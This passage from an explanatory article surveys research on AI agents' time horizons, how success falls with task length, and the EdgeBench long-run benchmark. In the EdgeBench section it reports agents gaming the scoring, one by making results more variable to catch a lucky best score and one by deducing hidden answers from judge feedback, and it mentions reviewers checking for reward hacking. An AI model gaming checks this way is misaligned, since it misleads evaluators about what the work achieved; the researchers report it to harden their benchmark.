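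The formula for constant errors shows why repeating a whole task is an inefficient way to cope with length. When p is 99%, one attempt has an even chance of completing 69 steps. With 50 independent attempts and a perfect checker, there is an even chance that at least one completes 426 steps. With 2,500 attempts, the length rises only to 815 steps. Each additional step requires about 1% more attempts, so the computation needed grows exponentially with length, whereas the computation needed to vote on every step grows only as s·ln(s).

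## Human working time as a measure of task difficulty

The size of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle can naturally be measured in moves, but fixing a bug or training an image classifier has no agreed list of steps to count. The evaluation group METR measures such tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best AI agents rose from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026.

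### How METR calculates a time horizon

The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has four steps.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes after one, two and four hours give a length of two hours.
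2. Each agent makes six independent attempts at every task. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.
3. For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. With p for the probability of success and t for the length of the task, the curve is ln(p/(1 − p)) = β·log₂(h/t), where METR chooses h and β to fit the agent's results.
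4. The 50% horizon is h, since the right-hand side is zero when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The steepness β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.6, chosen here as an example, the curve gives these values:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
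| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The same agent has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over one minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% horizon is also less informative than it looks. A two-parameter curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations. If an agent gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on any task.

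A 50% success rate on tasks of a given length is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time therefore leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular agent.

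METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one problem each and finish within the hour. Scoring the batch as one task would be the kind of amalgamation that Zhou and colleagues criticised.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Solving the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi would take a person 12 days at one move per second, but it is not a long task by this standard. A simple rule gives the position after any number of moves, so many people could work out different parts of the solution at once.

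The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs or goes unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The record since 2025

Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in a March 2025 paper. They found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also fitted the trend to models released from 2023 onwards, leaving out the shortest tasks, and the result agreed with the trend since 2019.

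The two trends no longer match when new tasks are added. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
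| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The close match in the first row is weak evidence that the trend is robust, because version 1.1 reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test on the new tasks. For models since 2023, where METR had new measurements, the doubling time fell by a fifth, and the new estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the choice of tasks and to chance, so the choice of tasks can affect the growth rate as well as the horizons.

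The table below gives some of the January estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
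| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The January figures for the newest models were probably somewhat too high. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted parameters from taking extreme values. According to METR's note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

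The wide interval for Opus 4.6 shows a more serious problem. When an agent solves most of the tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success drops to 50%. Human times are also less reliable for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

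On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase per year.

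The longest time horizons may already exceed a week. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities.

The update also included tasks that require judgment, on which the models did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a working week therefore applies only to work whose results a program can check.

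### Is it a scaling law?

METR's method involves two separate fits. The first relates one agent's success to human time, with the agent held fixed. Rearranging its formula gives

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^(β/ln 2)

The odds of success thus follow a power law in task length. With β at 0.6, the exponent is −0.87, so doubling the length multiplies the odds by 0.55. This fit resembles a scaling law for task difficulty, with human time as the complexity variable.

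METR originally let the slope β differ between agents. In a 2026 research note for METR, Barry gave every agent the same β and got better predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) repeated the comparison in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that the shared β did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared β, all agents have the same exponent, and a better agent differs only in its coefficient. The 80% horizon is also a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

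The doubling times come from the second fit, which relates an agent's horizon to its release date. Release date is a proxy for the inputs that improve models. Developers have spent more on training, found better algorithms, and trained their models more heavily on programming. If any of these trends slows, the doubling time could change even if capability still depends on resources in the same way.

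Training compute is the obvious candidate for a real input. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) found that compute and time horizons had grown at about the same rate, roughly three- to fourfold a year. Taken at face value, this implies the horizon is roughly proportional to training compute.

But algorithms improved over the same years, and the biological anchors retrospective puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the horizon's annual growth factor by the logarithm of this figure gives an exponent of 0.54 for the trend since 2019 and 0.82 for the trend since 2023. None of these exponents shows what extra compute does by itself, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same period fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, even if neither affects the other.

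Fogelson and colleagues also classify the time horizon as a power law in compute. Their formula requires a 90-fold increase in compute for each doubling of task length, which would take nearly two years if compute grows 10.7-fold a year, but measured horizons doubled in six and a half months. This mismatch is not very surprising, because real agents can correct their mistakes and human time need not be proportional to the number of tokens an agent writes.

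The models in METR's chart differ in almost everything, including their training data and the software that connects them to tools. A better test would be to train models of several sizes by the same method and measure each one's time horizon, as Jones did with the playing strength of Hex networks.

Forecasters mostly ignore this problem and extrapolate the trend line over release dates. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one working year, or 2,000 hours, in about 20 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or in about three years with a doubling time of 196.5 days. Even if the true starting horizon were 4 hours, that date would come only one year later at the faster rate and less than two years later at the slower rate.

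In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking that very fast progress might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was then a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had still been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024.

Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative. The November horizon of one working week roughly matches her 80th percentile, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

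The shape of the trend is uncertain too. METR found that an exponential curve fit the data for models up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But a forum post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched past results about equally well, though their forecasts differed greatly. The post also estimates the error in METR's 80% horizons at an order of magnitude.

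### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

The first fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models using item-response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same answers. Their method gives each task a difficulty and each model an ability, then fits a flexible curve that relates human time to difficulty and is shared by all models.

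Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into 79 families of related tasks, fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the families and predicted results on the rest. They repeated this until every family had been left out once. The flexible curve was more accurate than the shared straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models were outside METR's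 original confidence intervals.

Repeated attempts by the same model at the same task had the same outcome far more often than human working time would predict. If METR's curve gave the correct probability of success for every task and attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Repeating a task many times therefore adds less information than testing more tasks.

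The overall trend holds despite the flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of ability and rescaled them, the result was almost identical to METR's chart. METR's straight line may therefore measure ability well, even if labelling it in minutes is slightly wrong. The exponential growth also holds, since neither method uses release dates to estimate horizons.

Current models are far beyond the flat stretch, but there may be others among longer tasks. A small gain in ability would lengthen the horizon greatly on a flat stretch, while a large gain would barely change it on a steep one. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight relation continues beyond the tasks available so far, which take people up to about 30 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months depends partly on tasks in this less familiar range.

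Their analysis takes the human times as given. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, allowing for the small number of people who attempted each task, the failed attempts, and the tasks whose times METR had to estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. An error in all the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

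This is expected from a shift that affects all tasks equally, which changes the coefficient of the trend but not its growth rate. At a doubling time of 130.8 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of any milestone by about five months.

Human times also have likely errors in both directions. METR averages only successful attempts, and people who fail might have needed much longer, so the recorded times may be too short. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project could often finish sooner, so the recorded times are too long as a measure of ordinary work.

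An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the estimated growth rate. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an average professional would need, and the true horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this and asked METR for it.

### Other domains and messier work

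Almost all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If this is right, results from one domain can be used to estimate how fast horizons grow in another, but not how long those horizons are.

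In a reply published by Transformer, a critic of the METR chart disputes that the other domains are independent evidence. Many of the human times in those domains are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of these benchmarks. Such shared errors could make the trends look more alike than they are.

In some domains, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR, which found only a weak relation for questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Fitting a curve still produces a time horizon in such cases, but the horizon is not very informative, because agents do almost as well on tasks far longer than it as on tasks far shorter.

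Computer use is in between. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested five models on tasks that require operating ordinary software, and classed a task as hard for agents if their average score was below 0.3 out of 1. By this measure, 76% of the tasks that take people over two hours were hard, as were 57% of those that take half an hour to two hours and 44% of the shorter ones. Many of the short tasks were hard because agents struggled to interpret the screen and interact with the programs.

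A horizon may summarise results well, but it does not explain them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for mathematical programming problems using both METR's logistic curve and the exponential decay that a constant hazard rate would produce. The two curves gave similar horizons and ranked the models in much the same order. The study treats the horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not as constants of a model.

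Tasks also differ in how messy they are. METR rates its tasks on 16 factors that it expects to separate real work from tests. The average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Unlike much real work, METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope, and require little outside context. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even within this narrow range. Their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

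These results suggest that horizons are shorter for messy work, but they do not show whether those horizons also grow more slowly. There is some reason to think they do. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because answers are easy to check automatically. A fourth measure, on which models worked without external tools, showed no acceleration, although it covered only about a year before reasoning models arrived.

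Work inside companies offers a more direct comparison. Hong tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. The extrapolated 80% horizon for the best models in September 2026 was about 27 hours, but Naam's figures imply about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The gap was smaller when Naam compared the same models, but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

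Naam derived the 27-hour figure from Epoch AI's general index; METR did not measure it. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If a tenth of the internal tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this alone would cut the measured horizon by more than half. Nearly a fifth of the tasks would have to be impossible to explain a 33-fold gap this way.

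Naam's growth figures may matter more than the gap itself. From June to October 2026, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend. If that continues, forecasts based on METR's chart would be wrong about both the level and the growth rate for real work, and the error would increase with every doubling. Four months at one company is too little data to settle the matter.

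## How an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer

A 50% time horizon is one point on the curve of an agent's success rate against task length. A user who knows that an agent completes half of all two-hour tasks still doesn't know how often it will complete five-minute or two-day tasks. Those rates depend on the shape of the curve, which researchers have also used as evidence of how agents fail.

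### A constant hazard rate

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it stays constant, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay by the same formula, so Ord calls h the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why being able to do a day's work does not mean being able to do two days' work.

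Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one fails the whole task. This is the continuous version of the per-step formula for puzzles. It gives the same chance of success whether one treats an hour's work as one task or six ten-minute tasks. If the explanation is right, current agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's horizon at success rate p is its half-life multiplied by ln(p)/ln(0.5). This gives the same ratios as for the puzzles, so the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the half-life. Ord estimated that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be about 22 months.

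Ord found that exponential curves fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own logistic curves, with one free parameter instead of two, but did not test this formally. Human testers' results did not fit an exponential curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time.

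### A falling hazard rate

In early 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The shape parameter k is 1 when the hazard rate is constant, below 1 when it falls and above 1 when it rises. With k at 0.7, the hazard rate halves each time the agent gets ten times as far into a task. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The human estimate implies a 22% chance of success at 12 hours, which explains the anomaly Ord had noticed.

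In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the result because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Better models had a lower hazard rate throughout a task but similar values of k. If an agent with a k of 0.6 and a person each had a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, the person would be less likely than the agent to complete a 15-minute task (73% against 82%) but more likely to complete a 16-hour one (22% against 9%).

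In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons are also shorter than they would be under a constant hazard rate. They are roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons instead of a third. A ratio of one fifth corresponds to a Weibull shape parameter of 0.7.

The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. The logistic curve uses a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average that METR gives in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

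| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | Success at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 71% | 25% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 24 minutes | 17 seconds | 65% | 32% | 5% |
| METR's logistic | 24 minutes | 36 seconds | 65% | 35% | 14% |

All three curves pass through 50% at two hours, so they are close near that point, where data is most informative about the horizon. At one hour, they differ by about six percentage points. The success rate on 100 independent one-hour tasks would have a standard error of nearly five points, and METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks, many of them related.

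The curves differ more for very short and very long tasks, but agents rarely fail the very short ones or complete the very long ones. For 100 one-minute tasks, a constant hazard rate predicts 0.6 failures, the Weibull curve 2.4 and the logistic curve 1.6. If all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more took 16 hours, the Weibull curve would predict one or two successes and the logistic curve about four.

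Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead. Ord reports that in Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, a much larger gap than in the example above. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain. A published 50% horizon is therefore of little help to anyone who needs an agent to be 99% reliable.

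### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

More data of the same kind would show which curve fits best, but not whether the hazard rate falls during a task, because the success curve averages over tasks that differ in difficulty per minute. If, at every length, half of the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and half have a half-life of eight hours, the hazard rate is constant within every task. Yet in the combined data, the chance of failing falls from 27% in the first half-hour to 20% in the second and 14% in the third, and eventually approaches 4%. This happens because the tasks the agent has not yet failed are increasingly the easy ones.

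An agent's hazard rate could appear to fall during a task only because the data mix tasks with different constant hazard rates. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proved that it could explain the whole effect. Any Weibull curve with k up to 1 is identical to some mixture of constant hazard rates, and so is any logistic curve with a slope of up to 0.69 per doubling. METR's average slope of 0.6 is within that range. A fitted k of 0.7 for the whole set of tasks is even compatible with a hazard rate that rises within each task.

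How quickly an agent's score falls as tasks get longer depends on the type of task. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under five minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that the type of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model did.

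Running an agent several times on the same task can help to separate the two explanations.

1. If the hazard rate is constant within a task, succeeding twice at a task of length t is as likely as succeeding once at an equally hard task of length 2t. In both cases the chance is the square of the chance at length t.
2. This holds for easy tasks and for hard ones, so it also holds for a mixture, provided that the mixture is the same at every length.
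3. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon.
4. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the horizon for four successes should be less than a quarter, because the later parts of a long task are safer than a fresh start. If the hazard rate rises, it should be more than a quarter.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon for four successes was about 1/2.4 of the ordinary one. This suggests a rising hazard rate, the opposite of Hamilton's result. Zhao's own estimates mostly suggest a rising rate too. In the main analysis of METR's newer data, nine of the ten models with the longest horizons had a k significantly above 1. None of the ten did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, so the result depends on the choice of tasks. No version of the analysis found significant evidence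 of a falling hazard rate.

Even a k above 1 would not prove that agents become more error-prone as they work, because the method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao tested an assumption of this kind with chains of simple arithmetic steps, in which the first 24 steps of a 48-step problem were identical to a 24-step problem. Qwen3-8B got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop when the problem grew from 48 to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to have been the main cause.

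If the same is true of METR's tasks, a constant hazard rate could look like a rising one. METR's data records only whether an agent completed each task, and Zhao showed that this problem generally can't be detected from such data. Researchers could detect it by recording whether the agent is still on track at fixed checkpoints, if the tasks have comparable beginnings.

For now, the Weibull and logistic curves are reasonable summaries of how success falls with task length, but they are not good evidence for Ord's original view that agents rarely recover from mistakes, or for the later view that agents fail less often the further they get into a task.

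Records of individual steps are more direct evidence, though they also have problems. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, studied 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software tools such as calendars and databases. In 515 cases, a model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others. Lee compared the tools used in each attempt with those used in most successful attempts by other models. Successful and failed attempts were similar for the first half and then diverged. After an unusual tool call, the chance that the next call was also unusual rose by about 23 percentage points.

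Lee concludes that small deviations build up and cause failure. If so, the hazard rate rises during a run and steps are not independent. But an agent that is already failing for some other reason may try unusual tools, so the deviations could be a symptom rather than the cause. Either way, unusual tool use may be a useful warning. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the most unusual tool use, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

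### Long runs and failed runs

An agent's step count is even easier to misread than the human time a task requires. Several studies have found that failed runs are longer than successful ones, which suggests that a long run is a sign of failure. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source software. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%.

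But all 19 agents also took more steps on harder tasks, where they failed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison the relation reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks.

This does not mean that making an agent work longer would help, because the comparison on each task was between different agents. The better agents tended to read more code before their first edit and to spend more of their steps on testing. Each agent attempted each task only once, so we cannot tell from the data whether the same agent succeeds more often when it works longer on the same task. A rule that stopped every long run would probably stop many careful agents on hard tasks.

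### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, usually at least 30 of them. They wanted to know whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the spread of its answers around their average. The random share of the error, which the researchers call "error-incoherence", is variance divided by total error.

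In the coding tasks, a program either passes or fails each of several tests. If a model passes a given test in a fraction q of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − q, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − q)², and the variance, q(1 − q). The random share of the error is the variance divided by the error. Suppose two models each pass half of all tests on average. One always fails the same half and passes the rest, so its random share is zero. The other has an even chance on every test, so its random share is 50%, the highest possible at that success rate.

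Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice exams, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. They sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them or by how many actions it took. The random share of the models' errors increased with length in every setting where they could measure it.

Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split each model's attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but random error made up a much larger share of the total error in the longer half.

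Whether longer reasoning causes the randomness is less clear. A forum post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that for many questions, a short argument could support only one or two answers, but a long argument could support more. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Models might also both reason longer and give more varied answers when they are unsure. When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This is hard to explain if longer reasoning by itself increases the random share.

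Averaging several answers reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so it helps more when a larger share of the errors is random. When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell by a factor of E and the bias stayed the same. The solution to the million-move Tower of Hanoi used voting to reduce random errors in the same way.

Model size has a mixed effect on the random share of errors. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard exam questions. The random share fell on easy questions, but on the hardest it stayed level or rose, though the trend there was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks came closer to the minimum, but their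 bias shrank faster than their variance, so the random share rose.

The paper's abstract emphasised the cases in which larger models had a higher random share. RobertM objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that in most experiments this share stayed the same or fell as models grew. The research team accepted some of the criticism and agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. In a summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues call the relation with model size inconsistent and the relation with length their most robust finding.

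The researchers also conclude that if errors on long tasks are mostly random, failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond the evidence. The random share measures the proportion of error that is random, not the total amount, so a model that almost never fails could have a very high random share. Bias, or systematic error, also includes inability. A weak model that always gives the same wrong answer has a random share of zero without pursuing any goal. Finally, the researchers chose tasks with clear targets, for which they thought the models' training goals were roughly right. They expect systematic error to become dominant as models improve when goals are badly specified.

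## Score against hours of interaction with an environment

The comparisons of long and short runs could not show whether an agent does better when it works longer on the same task. To test this, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and recorded how their scores rose. They report in *EdgeBench* that the average score follows an S-curve against the logarithm of interaction time, which is the time an agent spends working in an environment and receiving feedback during one run.

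### Twelve hours on one task

The benchmark, also called EdgeBench, has 39 tasks in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in combinatorial optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. One task is to rewrite the program Git in another programming language, and another is to reconstruct the first detected gravitational wave from raw detector data. For tasks where the researchers recorded how long human experts needed, the average was 57.2 hours and the maximum was 320. Scores run from 0 to 100 with partial credit, so an agent can keep improving its score without completing the task.

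The agent gets feedback through two loops. In the fast inner loop, it edits its files, runs its own tests and reads the errors. In the slower outer loop, it submits its work to a judge, a separate program that holds the hidden tests or marking criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis. The software also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the record of scores does not depend only on how often the agent submits.

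Each reported score is the best so far, so an agent that scores 40, then 55, then 30 is reported as scoring 40, 55 and 55. This makes sense because a user would keep the best version, but it also rewards luck. While building the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found an agent that had made its NetHack player's results more variable to raise the chance of a lucky score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. Another agent worked out the hidden answers to a fluid-dynamics task from the errors the judge reported on more than 400 submissions, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. The researchers revised or dropped the affected tasks and tightened the rules on submissions and feedback, but they acknowledge that some exploits may remain.

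The main experiment covered five models from the first half of 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1. For each model, the researchers scheduled three 12-hour runs per task, or 402 learning curves. Including longer runs, the experiments totaled about 38,000 hours.

### The log-sigmoid curve

Zhu and colleagues averaged the best-so-far scores over all tasks and fitted

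S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the interaction time. S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling, and β is its steepness. This is the logistic curve with the logarithm of time on the horizontal axis, so they call it log-sigmoid. Rearranging it gives

S / (S_max − S) = (t/t_mid)^β

The ratio of points gained to points still available is therefore a power law in time, with β as its exponent.

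A curve through Opus 4.8's published average scores at 2, 4 and 12 hours has S_max = 54.3, t_mid = 0.83 hours and β = 1.06. At 8 hours, the curve gives a score of 54.3 / (1 + (0.83/8)^1.06) = 49.8, which matches the measured average.

| Hours | Score from the curve | Measured average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.0 | |
| 1 | 29.8 | |
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| 6 | 48.4 | 48.1 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
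| 10 | 50.7 | 50.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | 52.8 | |
| 72 | 53.8 | |

On this curve, Opus's score rises more in the first hour than in the next 71. After the first few hours, each doubling of time roughly halves the score's distance to the ceiling.

Over 12 hours, the researchers' own fits had an R² of at least 0.997 for all five models. The same formula described the average of each task family well, although the smaller families were noisier. Four models worked on 80 of the tasks for 28 hours, and two models worked on 18 of them for 72 hours. New fits of the formula to these longer runs had an R² of at least 0.993, but they were not forecasts from the first 12 hours.

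Zhu and colleagues made one forecast. They fitted each model's curve to the first 6.5 hours of the 12-hour run and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point for every model. This is better evidence for the law than any of the fits, but the test was fairly easy because it covered less than one doubling of time and the five average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12.

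### How much the good fit shows

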